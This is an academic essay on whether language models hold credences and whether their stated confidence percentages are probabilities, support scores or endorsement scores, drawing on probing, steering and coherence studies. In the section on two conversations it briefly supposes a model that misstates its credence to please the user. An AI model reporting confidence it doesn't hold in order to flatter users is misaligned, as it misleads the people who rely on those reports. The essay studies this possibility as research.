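Reading a credence from token probabilities requires a rule that connects words to propositions. The probability of "Yes" alone is too low, because "Sure" also affirms the claim. Adding the probabilities of all the affirmative words still leaves some probability on irrelevant ones, such as "triangle". Dividing the affirmative total by the total for affirmations and denials solves that problem, but leaves out "probably" and "perhaps", which also express attitudes to the claim. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". Rewording the question also changes the probabilities.

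Keeling and Street's argument about chance is their weakest. A noisy instrument can still be informative, and if a model's answers cluster between 68% and 72%, "about 70% confident" might well be true. Keeling and Street allow that repeated reports could work this way, as they do in people. Chance is also easy to remove. At a temperature near 0, the program nearly always picks the most likely token, so the model writes the same percentage each time. But that percentage could still come from habits in the training text, so repeating the measurement can't show that the attributions are true, though nobody has shown that they are false.

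### A credence defined by yes and no

Hofweber and colleagues adopt the rule that Keeling and Street reject. For a claim *p*, they take the model's token probabilities after the question "Is it the case that *p*?" The total for all ways of assenting is as(*p*), the total for all ways of dissenting is ds(*p*), and the model's credence is

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

If assent to the broken compressor has a probability of 0.54, dissent has 0.06 and evasive replies have the remaining 0.40, the credence is 0.54/0.60 = 0.90. Hofweber and colleagues leave hedged answers out of the formula on purpose. A speaker should say "I'm certain" only with a high credence, so they want to measure the credence first and then judge whether the hedge fits it. However, the result can then depend on replies the model would rarely give. If "probably" has a probability of 0.95, "yes" 0.04 and "no" 0.01, the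 credence is 0.04/0.05 = 0.80.

Their larger question is whether models ought to have coherent credences at all. A toaster can't be irrational, because norms of rationality don't apply to it. The argument that they apply to some models runs as follows:

1. A belief is defective if it is false. Imagining is different, since nothing is wrong with imagining oneself as a head chef.
2. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text have the job of predicting text. A false state that helps with this is not defective, so it is not a belief.
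3. Further training that rewards truthful answers can give internal states the job of being true. If those states represent the world, which Hofweber and colleagues assume, they can then be beliefs.
4. A believer that aims at truth should have credences as close to the truth as possible, and incoherent credences are needlessly far from it.
5. Models trained for truthfulness therefore ought to have coherent credences.

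The fourth step rests on a theorem by James Joyce. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 that the compressor broke and 0.6 that it didn't. If it broke, the summed squared errors are 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45, and if it didn't, they are 0.7² + 0.4² = 0.65. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45 give lower totals in both cases, 0.405 and 0.605. The theorem says that for every incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set with a lower total error whatever the facts are.

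Hofweber and colleagues concede that human raters reward what the raters believe to be true, which may not be close enough to truth. The definition and the argument are also in tension. On their account, beliefs can come from training that rewards truthful replies. But Wagner and Abend's argument implies that a model that maximizes this reward would put almost all its probability on "yes" even for a claim with a 60% chance of being true, so the formula would give a credence near 1. The formula better suits a model before reward training, but Hofweber and colleagues generally find no beliefs in such models.

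An incoherent result would also be hard to interpret, because it could be a failure of rationality or could faithfully reflect training text whose writers contradict one another. Hofweber and colleagues propose to distinguish these explanations by training models from scratch on text with a known amount of incoherence.

### Standards for an internal belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) look for beliefs inside the network instead. The usual way to elicit a person's credence is to offer bets or pay for accurate forecasts, but a model can't receive the money and may not care about it. Researchers can, however, inspect and alter every number in the network. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal representation a belief, and a representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

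The first is accuracy on questions where the model should know the answer, which isn't enough by itself. One set of probes classified statements about common facts as true or false with more than 80% accuracy, but when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes' classifications had depended on something that correlated with truth in the original sentences, rather than on truth itself.

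Coherence requires credences to roughly obey the probability axioms and stay stable when a claim is reworded. It also requires the method to work on combinations of claims, such as "the power went off and the compressor broke". Properties other than truth can also meet these requirements. For example, "most Westerners believe it" can be nearly as consistent as "it is true".

If uniformity holds, the same method of reading the representation should work for statements about cities, numbers and freezers. Marks and Tegmark found that the pattern marking truth differed between positive and negative statements about cities, which is some evidence against uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that uniformity is partly a matter of convenience, since a model could track truth in a piecemeal way that researchers can't yet read.

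The last standard, use, requires that the network rely on the representation to produce its output. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain, and researchers then alter its representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" from true to false. If the model now recommends a newspaper, that is evidence that it uses the representation. General tests are harder because a model can use true beliefs to deceive as well as to inform, and its output differs between the two cases.

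Herrmann and Levinstein found no method that met all four standards. These standards are also stricter than interpretationism requires, since an interpretationist can attribute beliefs without finding a single representation of truth.

### A forecast, a pessimist and two conversations

Suppose a user pastes in a weather forecast with a 30% chance of rain and asks how likely rain is. The model writes 30%. It may have adopted the forecast as its own credence, which would be sensible, or it may only be repeating it. A probe might not distinguish these cases, because it could detect what forecasters say instead of what the model believes. New evidence could distinguish them, because a model that is only repeating the forecast will still write 30% after the user adds that heavy rain is falling a mile upwind. An interpretationist would also ask the model to plan a picnic, and would doubt that 30%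 was its credence if every plan assumed a downpour.

Suppose the user asks the model to play a gloomy repairer, and the repairer gives a 95% chance that the compressor is broken. Hofweber and colleagues' contrast between believing and imagining seems to fit, since a false line in a play is not a mistake. But their formula depends on the prompt, so it gives a credence near 1 if the gloomy repairer would almost always answer "yes". They restrict the definition to "revealed belief" and say it fails for models that lie. Role-play causes the same problem without deceit. A researcher with a representation that met Herrmann and Levinstein's standards could check whether the model's internal estimate stayed the same while the written percentage rose.

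In the last case, a model gets the same facts in two conversations and writes 70% for the compressor in one and 40% in the other. Goldstein and Levinstein call this kind of instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that chatbots have beliefs and desires. They offer two possible replies. Each conversation might be a separate agent with its own beliefs, or there might be one stable agent that doesn't always say what it believes, perhaps because it wants to please the user. If the second reply is right, the model has a stable credence, but we can't rely on the stated percentage to tell us what it is. Testing that reply requires a prediction, such as that the model will give lower percentages to users who say they can't afford a new compressor.

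### Who would hold the credence

The network is one candidate for what holds the credence. Its weights, the numbers fixed in training, are the same in every conversation and could store lasting dispositions to believe things. Its activations, the temporary patterns that arise as it processes a prompt, could be momentary beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that questions about representation mainly concern the network, while questions about action concern the chatbot built on it.

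A conversation may be a better candidate for the holder of a credence about one freezer, because it contains the facts about that freezer. A persona, such as the gloomy repairer, seems to have opinions in the way a character in a novel does. Readers can say what the character believes without supposing that anyone believes it.

The choice of believer affects what the three freezer percentages show. They came from separate conversations, and if each conversation is a separate believer, no single believer held all three credences. Three human repairers could likewise say 70%, 60% and 50% without any of them being incoherent, but they would have different experience, while the three conversations used the same network and the same facts. Herrmann and Levinstein note that every new conversation starts from the same state, with no memory of earlier prompts. Only the question differed, and asking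 about the plug provides no evidence about it. The sum of 180% therefore still counts against the idea that the network has one stable view of the freezer. To test a single conversation as the believer, the user would have to ask all three questions in it, but the model could then adjust its later answers to fit the earlier ones.

### Having a credence and reporting it

Whether a model has credences and whether its stated percentages report them are separate questions. A model could write well-calibrated percentages by imitating a good forecaster, without having credences, and one that has them could still write 95% by default. A percentage reports a credence only if changing the credence would change the percentage, even when the facts in the prompt stay the same.

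Careful wording in a prompt can't guarantee that a model's stated percentage is a probability. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) lists ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", with a range of probabilities for each, and explains that they reflect the probability that the answer is correct. This request is clear, but a model could still choose "Likely" because the answer sounds plausible. Kumaran and colleagues' experiments on images don't resolve this either, because they measured scores inside the network, not the percentages a model writes.

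A sum of 180% could come from incoherent credences or from inaccurate reports of coherent ones. It could also come from a model that has no credences about the freezer and is rating how well each explanation fits the facts.

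## The percentage as a strength of endorsement

A rating of how well an explanation fits the facts is only one kind of endorsement score. A high percentage for the broken compressor could mean that the model is ready to give that answer to the user, that it agrees with whatever a question proposes, or that the evidence favors the compressor. Each of these scores differs from a probability in its own way, so each needs its own test.

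Readiness to commit depends on more than the chance of being right. A repairer who is 90% sure the compressor is at fault might refuse to blame it if a mistake would cost the customer a new freezer, but might blame it when only 40% sure if the customer insists on an answer and every other explanation is less likely. Such a score predicts what the model will do with its answer, but a user would also have to know how cautious the model is to work out the chance that the answer is right.

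Survey researchers use the term acquiescence for people's tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate that the effect in people is around 10%. An acquiescent model would give a high percentage to "the compressor broke" and also to "the compressor didn't break". (Suggestibility, a rise in a claim's percentage merely because someone put the claim to the model, is a related effect.)

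Support is the degree to which evidence favors a claim. It is easy to confuse with probability because evidence for a claim makes the claim more probable.

### Strong support for an improbable claim

Suppose the probabilities start at 90% for the compressor, 9% for the power cut and 1% for the plug. Then somebody notices a vacuum cleaner beside the freezer's socket. If a vacuum cleaner is 11 times as likely to be there when somebody has pulled the plug as when they haven't, the odds that somebody pulled the plug rise from 1:99 to 11:99, or 1:9. That probability rises from 1% to 10%, while the compressor falls to 82% and the power cut to 8%.

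The evidence about the vacuum cleaner strongly supports the plug explanation and halves the odds of the compressor explanation. But the compressor is still about eight times as probable as the plug. A model would therefore rate the plug highest if its percentages measured support, but would give it only 10% if they measured probability.

Philosophers call this kind of support confirmation, and they measure it in several ways. The plug gained 9 percentage points, and its odds grew 11-fold. A claim that goes from 50% to 60% gains more points, but its odds grow only 1.5-fold. So even two models that both reported support could disagree about which claim has more support if they used different measures.

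Confirmation can't explain why all three original freezer percentages were high. The probabilities of the three explanations sum to 100% before and after any evidence, so if one rises, another must fall, and no evidence can confirm all three. Fit can explain it, because we would expect a warm freezer after a broken compressor, a power cut or a pulled plug. All three explanations fit that fact well, although it doesn't favor any of them over the others.

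### Support in human judgments

People's probability judgments can depend on how someone describes the possibilities. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, which they call hypotheses, and not to the events themselves. The judged probability that a hypothesis H is true rather than an alternative A is

P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

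where s(H) is the support that the person finds for H. A vague description, such as "something other than the compressor", usually brings fewer possibilities to mind than a list of them, so it gets less support.

This formula can produce the freezer percentages. Suppose the compressor has support of 7, the power cut 4.5 and the plug 3, and "something else" has support of 3 each time. The judged probabilities are then 7/10, 4.5/7.5 and 3/6, or 70%, 60% and 50%. If the person instead considers all three explanations by name and gives each its full support, the results are 7/14.5, 4.5/14.5 and 3/14.5, or 48%, 31% and 21%, which sum to 100%.

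Tversky and Koehler also found that evidence compatible with the hypotheses increases the excess over 100%. If new facts doubled the support for each named explanation but left "something else" at 3, the percentages would rise to 82%, 75% and 67%. The excess was smaller when people judged frequencies instead of probabilities, so the wording of a question can affect the answer even when the facts are the same.

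The theory makes a stricter prediction for two alternatives. Swapping H and A in the formula gives two numbers that must sum to 1, and people's judgments did sum to about 1. A model that gives 70% to a claim and 60% to its denial therefore isn't following the formula. It might be reporting s(H) without dividing by the total, or agreeing with both statements.

People may also report support in place of probability. In the best-known example of the conjunction fallacy, people read that Linda was an outspoken student who cared about social justice. Many then judge it more probable that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, which can't be true because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

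Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori (2008), in *Probability, confirmation, and the conjunction fallacy*, argue that people who rank "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller" are typically guided by sound assessments of confirmation, meaning how much the description of Linda supports each hypothesis. Suppose the description lowers the probability that Linda is a bank teller from 2% to 1%, but raises the probability that she is a feminist bank teller from 0.1% to 0.5%. "Feminist bank teller" is still less probable, but the description is evidence for it and against "bank teller". The formal argument works for several measures of confirmation.

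The proposal is disputed. Schupbach (2008), in *Is the Conjunction Fallacy tied to Probabilistic Confirmation?*, reported cases in which people committed the fallacy although the proposed conditions didn't hold, and others in which the conditions held but people tended not to commit it. Tentori and Crupi (2012), in *How the conjunction fallacy is tied to probabilistic confirmation*, replied that these results, properly interpreted, don't undermine their account, and added new data. Tentori, Crupi and Russo (2013) then varied the probability of the added detail separately from how strongly the evidence confirmed it. The results of all four of their studies favored confirmation as the explanation. The account may not cover every case, but it gives a plausible reason to think that people who are asked for a probability sometimes answer with a degree of support. Language models learn from human-written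 text, so they could have picked up the same habit, though these experiments didn't test models.

### Predicting which answers a model will stand behind

Kumaran tested whether stated confidence measures readiness to commit. The design resembles an experiment in which a rat chooses left or right according to a mixture of odors, then decides whether to wait for a delayed reward. The rat's willingness to wait shows how confident it is. Unlike the rat, a language model can also state its confidence, so Kumaran could compare that statement with the model's later decision.

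In the first phase, a model answered a question. A separate prompt then showed it the question and its answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The model chose one of ten labels with probability ranges or, in another version, wrote a number from 0 to 100. In the second phase, the model saw the question and answer again and decided whether to give the answer to a fictitious user or withhold it. The first phase didn't mention this decision, and the second didn't show the model its stated confidence.

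Kumaran first tested four models that answered without reasoning: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B. The models answered factual questions from SimpleQA, which had four options each, and science and mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, which had ten options each. For comparison, Kumaran took the token probability of the chosen option and calibrated it on separate questions.

The table shows AUROCs for SimpleQA. The correctness columns show how well each score separated right answers from wrong ones, and the commitment columns show how well it separated answers the model gave from answers it withheld.

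| Model | Stated number, correctness | Stated number, commitment | Token probability, correctness | Token probability, commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Kumaran defines the decision–truth gap as the AUROC for commitment minus the AUROC for correctness. Across the eight combinations of model and question set, the gap for the confidence labels ranged from +0.05 to +0.26, with a median of +0.13. For the stated numbers it ranged from −0.05 to +0.25. The median was +0.20 after Kumaran excluded Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, where the model wrote 100 more than 98% of the time. For token probabilities the gap ranged from −0.06 to +0.14, with a median of +0.02, although Gemma 3 and GPT-4o had gaps of 0.10 or more on SimpleQA.

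The decision prompt included a warning that some questions had no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". When Kumaran repeated the test without this warning, GPT-4o withheld 35% of its SimpleQA answers instead of 72%, but the overall pattern of gaps was the same.

### Whether a truthful score could produce the gap

A model that states accurate probabilities can also have a large gap. Suppose it gives five answers at 80%, of which four are right, and five at 60%, of which three are right. If the model withholds every answer below 70%, its percentages predict its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. Their AUROC for correctness is only 0.62, because some answers at 80% are wrong and some at 60% are right. The gap between the two AUROCs is 0.38, although each percentage matches the share of its answers that are right.

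Kumaran tries to answer this objection by removing the part of stated confidence that token probabilities can explain. For each model and question set, a regression predicts stated confidence from the calibrated token probability. The residual is the stated confidence minus the predicted value, so it is positive when a model states more confidence than its token probability suggests.

After the token probabilities' contribution was removed from the confidence labels, the residuals still predicted commitment in all eight combinations (median AUROC 0.64), but they predicted correctness no better than chance (median 0.49). When Kumaran instead removed the labels' contribution from the token probabilities, the residuals predicted both correctness (0.69) and commitment (0.63). So the stated confidence contained something related to the model's decisions but not to whether it was right.

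Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were a truthful estimate plus random noise, the residual would be noise and would predict neither whether the model answers nor whether it is correct. But the noise would predict whether the model answers if that decision depends on the noisy score. Suppose two answers each have a 70% chance of being right, and the model withholds anything scored below 65%. Noise lowers one score to 60% and raises the other to 80%, so the model withholds the first answer and gives the second. Here the noise perfectly predicts the decision but not correctness. The residual analysis therefore doesn't rule out a noisy but truthful score.

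It does show that the noise doesn't arise only when the model writes the number. The model decided without access to its stated confidence, so something other than the evidence in the token probabilities must have affected both the decision and the stated confidence. This could be a readiness to stand behind certain answers, or a mistaken estimate of the chance of being right, perhaps because an answer looks familiar. A mistaken estimate can still be a credence, and Kumaran accepts that a subjective estimate of correctness need not be well calibrated to count as confidence.

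In several combinations, higher residuals went with fewer right answers. Kumaran takes this as evidence that the residual is not just extra information about the truth, but the subtraction alone could produce this pattern. If both scores share a component unrelated to truth, and token probabilities track truth better, subtracting the predicted part can remove more information about correctness than the stated confidence contained. In a more informative check on SimpleQA, Kumaran also controlled for whether the answer was right and for how often GPT-4o got the question right in 20 runs. Adding the difficulty measure barely changed how well the residual labels predicted commitment, so a shared impression that some questions are hard is unlikely to explain the result.

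### Reasoning models and changes inside the network

The gap also appears in models that reason before answering. Kumaran tested Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3 235B with reasoning on, Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B on the same two question sets and two others, difficult questions from SuperGPQA and the expert-level, free-form questions of Humanity's Last Exam. The gap for stated confidence was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of +0.16. On Humanity's Last Exam, Qwen 3 was right 9% of the time but withheld only 25% of its answers.

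These results are harder to interpret because the model's reasoning appeared in both the confidence prompt and the decision prompt. Doubts in that reasoning could have lowered both the stated confidence and the willingness to answer. Token probabilities were also a weaker comparison, because they were available for only seven combinations, and in four of those, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities did.

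Kumaran then used a probe to read Gemma 4's internal activity just after an answer, before the decision prompt. The probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether the model would later give that answer. A similar probe for correctness reached only 0.66. For activity read at the end of the question, before the answer, the AUROC for the later decision was 0.68, so most of the signal appeared once the model had an answer to evaluate.

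Some difference between the two probes is expected under any reading. The network makes the decision, so its activity can contain everything that determines the decision, but whether the answer is correct depends on facts the network may never have learned.

Kumaran also changed the activity directly, a technique called steering. To find a direction from low confidence to high, Kumaran subtracted the average activity for the 100 answers with the lowest stated confidence from the average for the 100 with the highest. Kumaran then removed the part that this direction shared with a similar one for token probabilities. Pushing Gemma 4's activity towards low confidence during the decision made the model withhold more answers. Pushing it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, possibly because the model already gave about 85% of its answers.

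The steering result shows that activity associated specifically with stated confidence can influence what Gemma 4 does. Differences in its stated confidence are therefore less likely to be only a habit of writing certain labels. But a credence should influence decisions too, so the result doesn't favor endorsement over credence. Kumaran couldn't repeat the test on Gemma 3, because its directions for stated confidence and token probability were too similar to separate.

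### How a model computes its stated confidence

An earlier study by Kumaran and five co-authors, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, examined when a model forms the confidence it later states. The model could evaluate its answer only when prompted for a rating, or it could evaluate the answer as soon as it has written it, store the result and retrieve it later. The experiments, mainly on Gemma 3 27B answering trivia questions, favored the second explanation.

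The relevant activity appeared at the line break just after the answer. Steering the network there raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the last token before the confidence rating, the effect was strongest in later layers, 30 to 35. One would expect this order if the model stores an evaluation and then retrieves it.

The researchers also swapped the activity at the line break from one question to another. Activity from a low-confidence answer lowered the stated confidence in a high-confidence answer, even though the text of the question and answer stayed the same. Swaps between answers with similar confidence had much less effect. The activity at the line break therefore carried information about confidence, not just the content of the answer.

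Another experiment blocked attention, the mechanism that lets one position in a text draw on earlier ones. With a short prompt, blocking the final position's access to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than a control did. Blocking its access to the line break changed about 21%. With a longer prompt, blocking access to the line break had no such effect, perhaps because the information reached the final position through other tokens. The researchers think storage and retrieval is the main route, but not necessarily the only one.

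The stored evaluation contained information beyond the token probabilities. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activity at the line break explained 38%. Changing activity at the position that produces the first word of the answer did not affect the rating. The researchers conclude that stated confidence reflects a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

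Such an evaluation could be an estimate of the chance that the answer is right, or a rating of its quality. The experiments don't show which it is, but in the process they describe, a model can rate an answer without comparing it with alternatives. If a model rated each of the three freezer explanations this way in a separate conversation, nothing in the process would make the ratings sum to 100%.

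### A tendency to answer "No"

Braun found no tendency for models to say "Yes" too often in English. We would expect such a tendency if stated percentages mainly reflected acquiescence. Braun tested five models, including GPT-4o and two Llama models, on nine tasks based on legal texts in English, German and Polish. A neutral prompt offered two options, such as "valid" or "void" for a contract clause. In other prompts, Braun asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, or whether it disagreed.

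In English, all five models rejected the proposed claim more often when they had to say "Yes" or "No". GPT-4o chose the second option 1,265 times out of 3,394 with the neutral prompt, but gave the equivalent answer, "No", 2,145 times with the yes-or-no prompt. Across the models, rejections increased by 31% to 203%. In German and Polish there was no clear pattern.

The evidence is weaker for Braun's conclusion that the models lean towards the word "No" even when it means agreement. With the neutral prompt, GPT-4o chose the first option 2,129 times and the second 1,265 times. Answering "No" to "Do you disagree?" corresponds to the first option, so if GPT-4o had been consistent, it would have said "No" 2,129 times. It said "No" only 1,476 times. Braun counts this as an increase by comparing it with the 1,265 choices of the second option. All five models said "No" less often than they would have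 if they had answered consistently.

Either way, the English results count against a general habit of accepting whatever claim a question contains. They are less informative about percentages, because a model could reject a claim and still give it a higher percentage than it would have if nobody had mentioned it. Braun also used only legal texts and one wording for each type of prompt, and the models are now old.

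### Whether models understand the scale

Models might also write strange percentages because they don't know what the numbers mean. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models to turn 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", into numbers between 0 and 100. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do and gave similar numbers for most of them, though usually somewhat higher ones. The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 on average and people at about 37.

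The models were more consistent than people about opposite terms. If "likely" and "unlikely" are exact opposites, their numbers should sum to 100. The models' averages summed to about 96, compared with 85 for people.

Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a new prompt what number the word meant. GPT-5.5's answers were within 4.5 points of the original number on average. Answering 50 every time would give an average error of 25 points, and four small models (Qwen 14B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and GPT-5.4 nano) did worse than that. Confusion about the scale could therefore explain some odd percentages from small models.

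This explanation works poorly for GPT-4o, which was tested in both this study and Kumaran's. Its average error in the round trip was 7 points, but its stated numbers still predicted its own decisions far better than they predicted whether it was right.

A model's own view of a claim can affect the number it gives a probability word, even when it has learned what the word means. Petridis and colleagues cite an experiment by Belem and colleagues in which models interpreted probability words in statements. The models gave the same word a higher number when they believed the statement than when they didn't, and the difference was much larger than in people.

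## Testing whether percentages for rival claims add up

Researchers can test additivity without knowing which claims are true. They ask a model about several logically related claims, then check whether a single set of probabilities could produce all the answers.

### What the rules require

Suppose the evidence about the freezer supports 50% for the compressor, 30% for the power cut and 20% for the plug. If a model's percentages are probabilities, they follow three rules:

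1. A claim and its negation sum to 100%, so "the compressor didn't break" gets 50%.
2. Claims that exclude one another and cover every possibility sum to 100%, as 50, 30 and 20 do.
3. A claim never gets a higher percentage than something it implies. If somebody pulled the plug, the compressor didn't break, so the plug can't get more than the 50% for "the compressor didn't break".

The original answers of 70%, 60% and 50% break the second rule, and no percentage for the negation can make them consistent. The first rule would require 30% for "the compressor didn't break", but the power-cut and plug claims each imply this, so giving them 60% and 50% would break the third rule.

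Endorsement scores should break the rules in a particular way. When a model knows the answer, it can back one explanation and reject the others, perhaps at 95%, 5% and 5%, which sum to 105%. When it knows little, it has no grounds for rejecting any of them and might give each one 60%. With probabilities, a model that knows less has to spread the same 100% more evenly over the rivals. If stated percentages are endorsement scores, we should therefore expect sums above 100%, with the largest sums where the model knows least. (A very cautious model could also give every claim a low score, which would push the sum below 100%.)

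### A claim and its negation

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested these rules on 160 items, each with three possible labels, only one of which applies. In 100 items, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first makes the second definitely true, definitely false or neither. In the other 60, it decides whether passages from a medical paper support a yes, a no or an uncertain answer to a research question. For every label, they asked whether it was true that the label applied and, in a separate request, whether it was true that it didn't. This produced 480 pairs of answers.

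Li and colleagues compared two systems. Jev, from the company TypeSafe, returns a probability instead of text. Qwen3.8-27B is an open language model, so they measured the token probability of "yes" as its first word and also had it write probabilities for "yes" and "no". Only the written probabilities are stated percentages. The table shows probabilities from 0 to 1 and counts a model as accepting a claim if it gives the claim a probability above 0.5.

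| Measure | Average gap between the pair's sum and 1 | Average sum | Pairs with both claims accepted | Pairs with both claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 1.05 | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated probability | 0.122 | 1.05 | 47 | 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, token probability | 0.293 | 0.74 | 4 | 196 |

Qwen3.8-27B's stated probabilities lean slightly towards accepting both a claim and its negation, while its token probabilities often reject both. For the label "entailment", the average token probability was 0.11 for "the label is entailment" and 0.42 for "the label is not entailment", which add up to 0.53 instead of 1. The direction of the error therefore depends partly on how researchers get a number out of the model, and a shortfall in token probabilities is weak evidence of what the model would write.

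The stated probabilities passed the negation test more often than Jev's did, but this is weak evidence that they are probabilities. About 70% of them were either 0.95 or 0.05, which sum to 1. A model that writes 0.95 for "yes" and 0.05 for "no" passes whenever its yes-or-no answers are consistent, even if the numbers are only labels. The results fit this description well, since the sum differed from 1 by more than 0.1 in 11.9% of pairs, and the model accepted or rejected both claims in the same share.

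Random variation between replies can also produce gaps. Li and colleagues asked Jev every question twice and estimated that a coherent system with the same variation would show an average gap of 0.013, about a fifth of Jev's actual gap. For Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities, they estimated 0.006 from a sample of 20 items. They made no estimate for the stated probabilities, although they used the setting that always picks the most likely token.

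Jev's advantage over the token probabilities also held in two other checks. Probabilities near 0 or 1 leave less room for error, so Li and colleagues compared pairs in which both systems gave the original claim a similar probability. The gaps were 0.028 for Jev and 0.257 for the token probabilities. When they instead removed labels whose negation is a double negative, such as "not contradiction", the gaps were 0.057 for Jev and 0.385 for the token probabilities.

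Sensitivity to wording is harder to rule out. With three labels, "not the first" and "either the second or the third" describe the same event, but Jev's probabilities for the two descriptions differed by 0.060 on average, which is nearly as large as its negation gap.

Li and colleagues added up the probabilities for all three labels. Jev's sums averaged 1.14 and exceeded 1 on 159 of the 160 items, while the sums of the token probabilities averaged 0.71. For stated probabilities they report only the negation test, but their averages for single labels imply a three-label sum of about 1.03. The average sum was 0.91 for the sentence pairs and 1.22 for the medical questions.

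Jev's errors partly match what we would expect from an endorsement score. Its probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to 1.13 on average when its probability for the claim was between 0.3 and 0.7, but to only 1.01 when that probability was near 0 or 1. However, on the sentence pairs, the sums were no further from 1 for items that people disagreed about.

### Confidence in alternative answers

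In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) proposed that models are most suggestible on topics about which they have little information. In their example, a model that has no information about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990.

In a real case, the researchers asked GPT-4.1 how many years Mohamed Abdelaziz Djaït served as Mufti of Tunisia. It answered two, but the correct answer is three. They then had the model state its confidence in every number from one to ten, each in a separate prompt. It gave 80% to five and to ten, and 100% to each of the others.

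To test the idea more widely, Wang and Stengel-Eskin had the small model Qwen3-8B generate ten possible answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions. They added up its confidence in the ten answers, giving less weight to duplicates. The questions it gets wrong are more often ones it has little information about. If having little information makes it more likely to endorse any answer it is shown, the total should be higher on those questions. If having little information lowers its confidence, the total should be lower. If its errors come from high confidence in particular wrong answers, the total should be similar on questions it gets right and wrong.

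The mean and median totals were higher on the questions the model got wrong, as suggestibility predicts. But some wrong answers had totals near 0, and many right answers had totals above 1. The researchers found the same trend in GPT-4.1 on harder factual questions and in claims from biographies. However, the trivia test used P(True), a token probability, so it is only indirect evidence for the hypothesis about stated percentages.

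The proposed correction divides a model's confidence in its answer by its total confidence in all the rivals. Wang and Stengel-Eskin assume that suggestibility multiplies the model's underlying confidence in every rival by the same factor, β. If the underlying values sum to 1, the raw values sum to β, and dividing by β recovers the underlying values. In practice, some alternatives repeat one another or are compatible with the original answer, so the formula weights them:

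adjusted confidence = f(a) / max(1, f(a) + Σ f(c) × u(c) × k(c))

f(a) is the raw confidence in the answer, and the sum covers the alternatives c. The weight u(c) is low for an alternative that repeats others, and k(c) is low for one that doesn't contradict the answer. A separate language model estimates both weights. The formula doesn't adjust the confidence when the weighted total is below 1, because the list may not include the right answer. In the Tunisian example, the weighted total is 9.56, so the adjusted confidence in "two" is 1/9.56, or about 10%.

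The table shows the effect of this correction on stated percentages for trivia questions.

| Model | Calibration error, raw | Calibration error, adjusted | AUROC, raw | AUROC, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.310 | 0.232 | 0.791 | 0.870 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.364 | 0.069 | 0.697 | 0.812 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.226 | 0.183 | 0.773 | 0.825 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.311 | 0.267 | 0.731 | 0.787 |

The rise in AUROC must come from differences between the totals, because dividing every percentage by the same number would have left the ranking unchanged. A model's confidence in the rival claims therefore contains information about whether its own answer is right, and a user who sees only one percentage doesn't get that information. For claims in biographies, however, the correction lowered Qwen3-8B's AUROC from 0.749 to 0.693, even though it reduced the model's calibration error from 0.327 to 0.181.

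Wang and Stengel-Eskin recommend averaging the adjusted confidence with the share of samples that gave that answer. On trivia questions, this further reduced the calibration error for three of the four models, to between 0.037 and 0.117, but raised it to 0.170 for Qwen3-1.7B.

The method needs a separate prompt for each claim, because a model given all the alternatives at once can make its numbers sum to 1 by arithmetic. On the trivia questions, percentages from a joint prompt had AUROCs between 0.596 and 0.786. Every model had a lower AUROC with the joint prompt than with the adjusted separate percentages, though for Gemma the difference was only 0.001.

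### How saturation can hide incoherence

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* finds large sums without giving the model any alternative answers. A Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters answered 1,500 difficult factual questions 16 times each, and after each answer it stated the probability that the answer was correct. The researchers grouped answers with the same meaning, averaged the stated probabilities within each group, and added up the averages.

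These sums differed from 1 by 5.055 on average. A sum can fall short of 1 by at most 1, so nearly all of this difference must come from sums far above 1. The stated probabilities were almost all close to 0 or 1. If a model gives six different answers and states nearly 100% for each, the sum is close to 6. The measure therefore mostly counts how many different answers the model gave nearly 100% in at least one run.

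In a smaller test of eight other models, the average difference ranged from 0.87 for Llama 3.3 70B to 7.50 for Qwen3-14B. The paper warns that some models may have mixed fractions with percentages, so these figures are less reliable.

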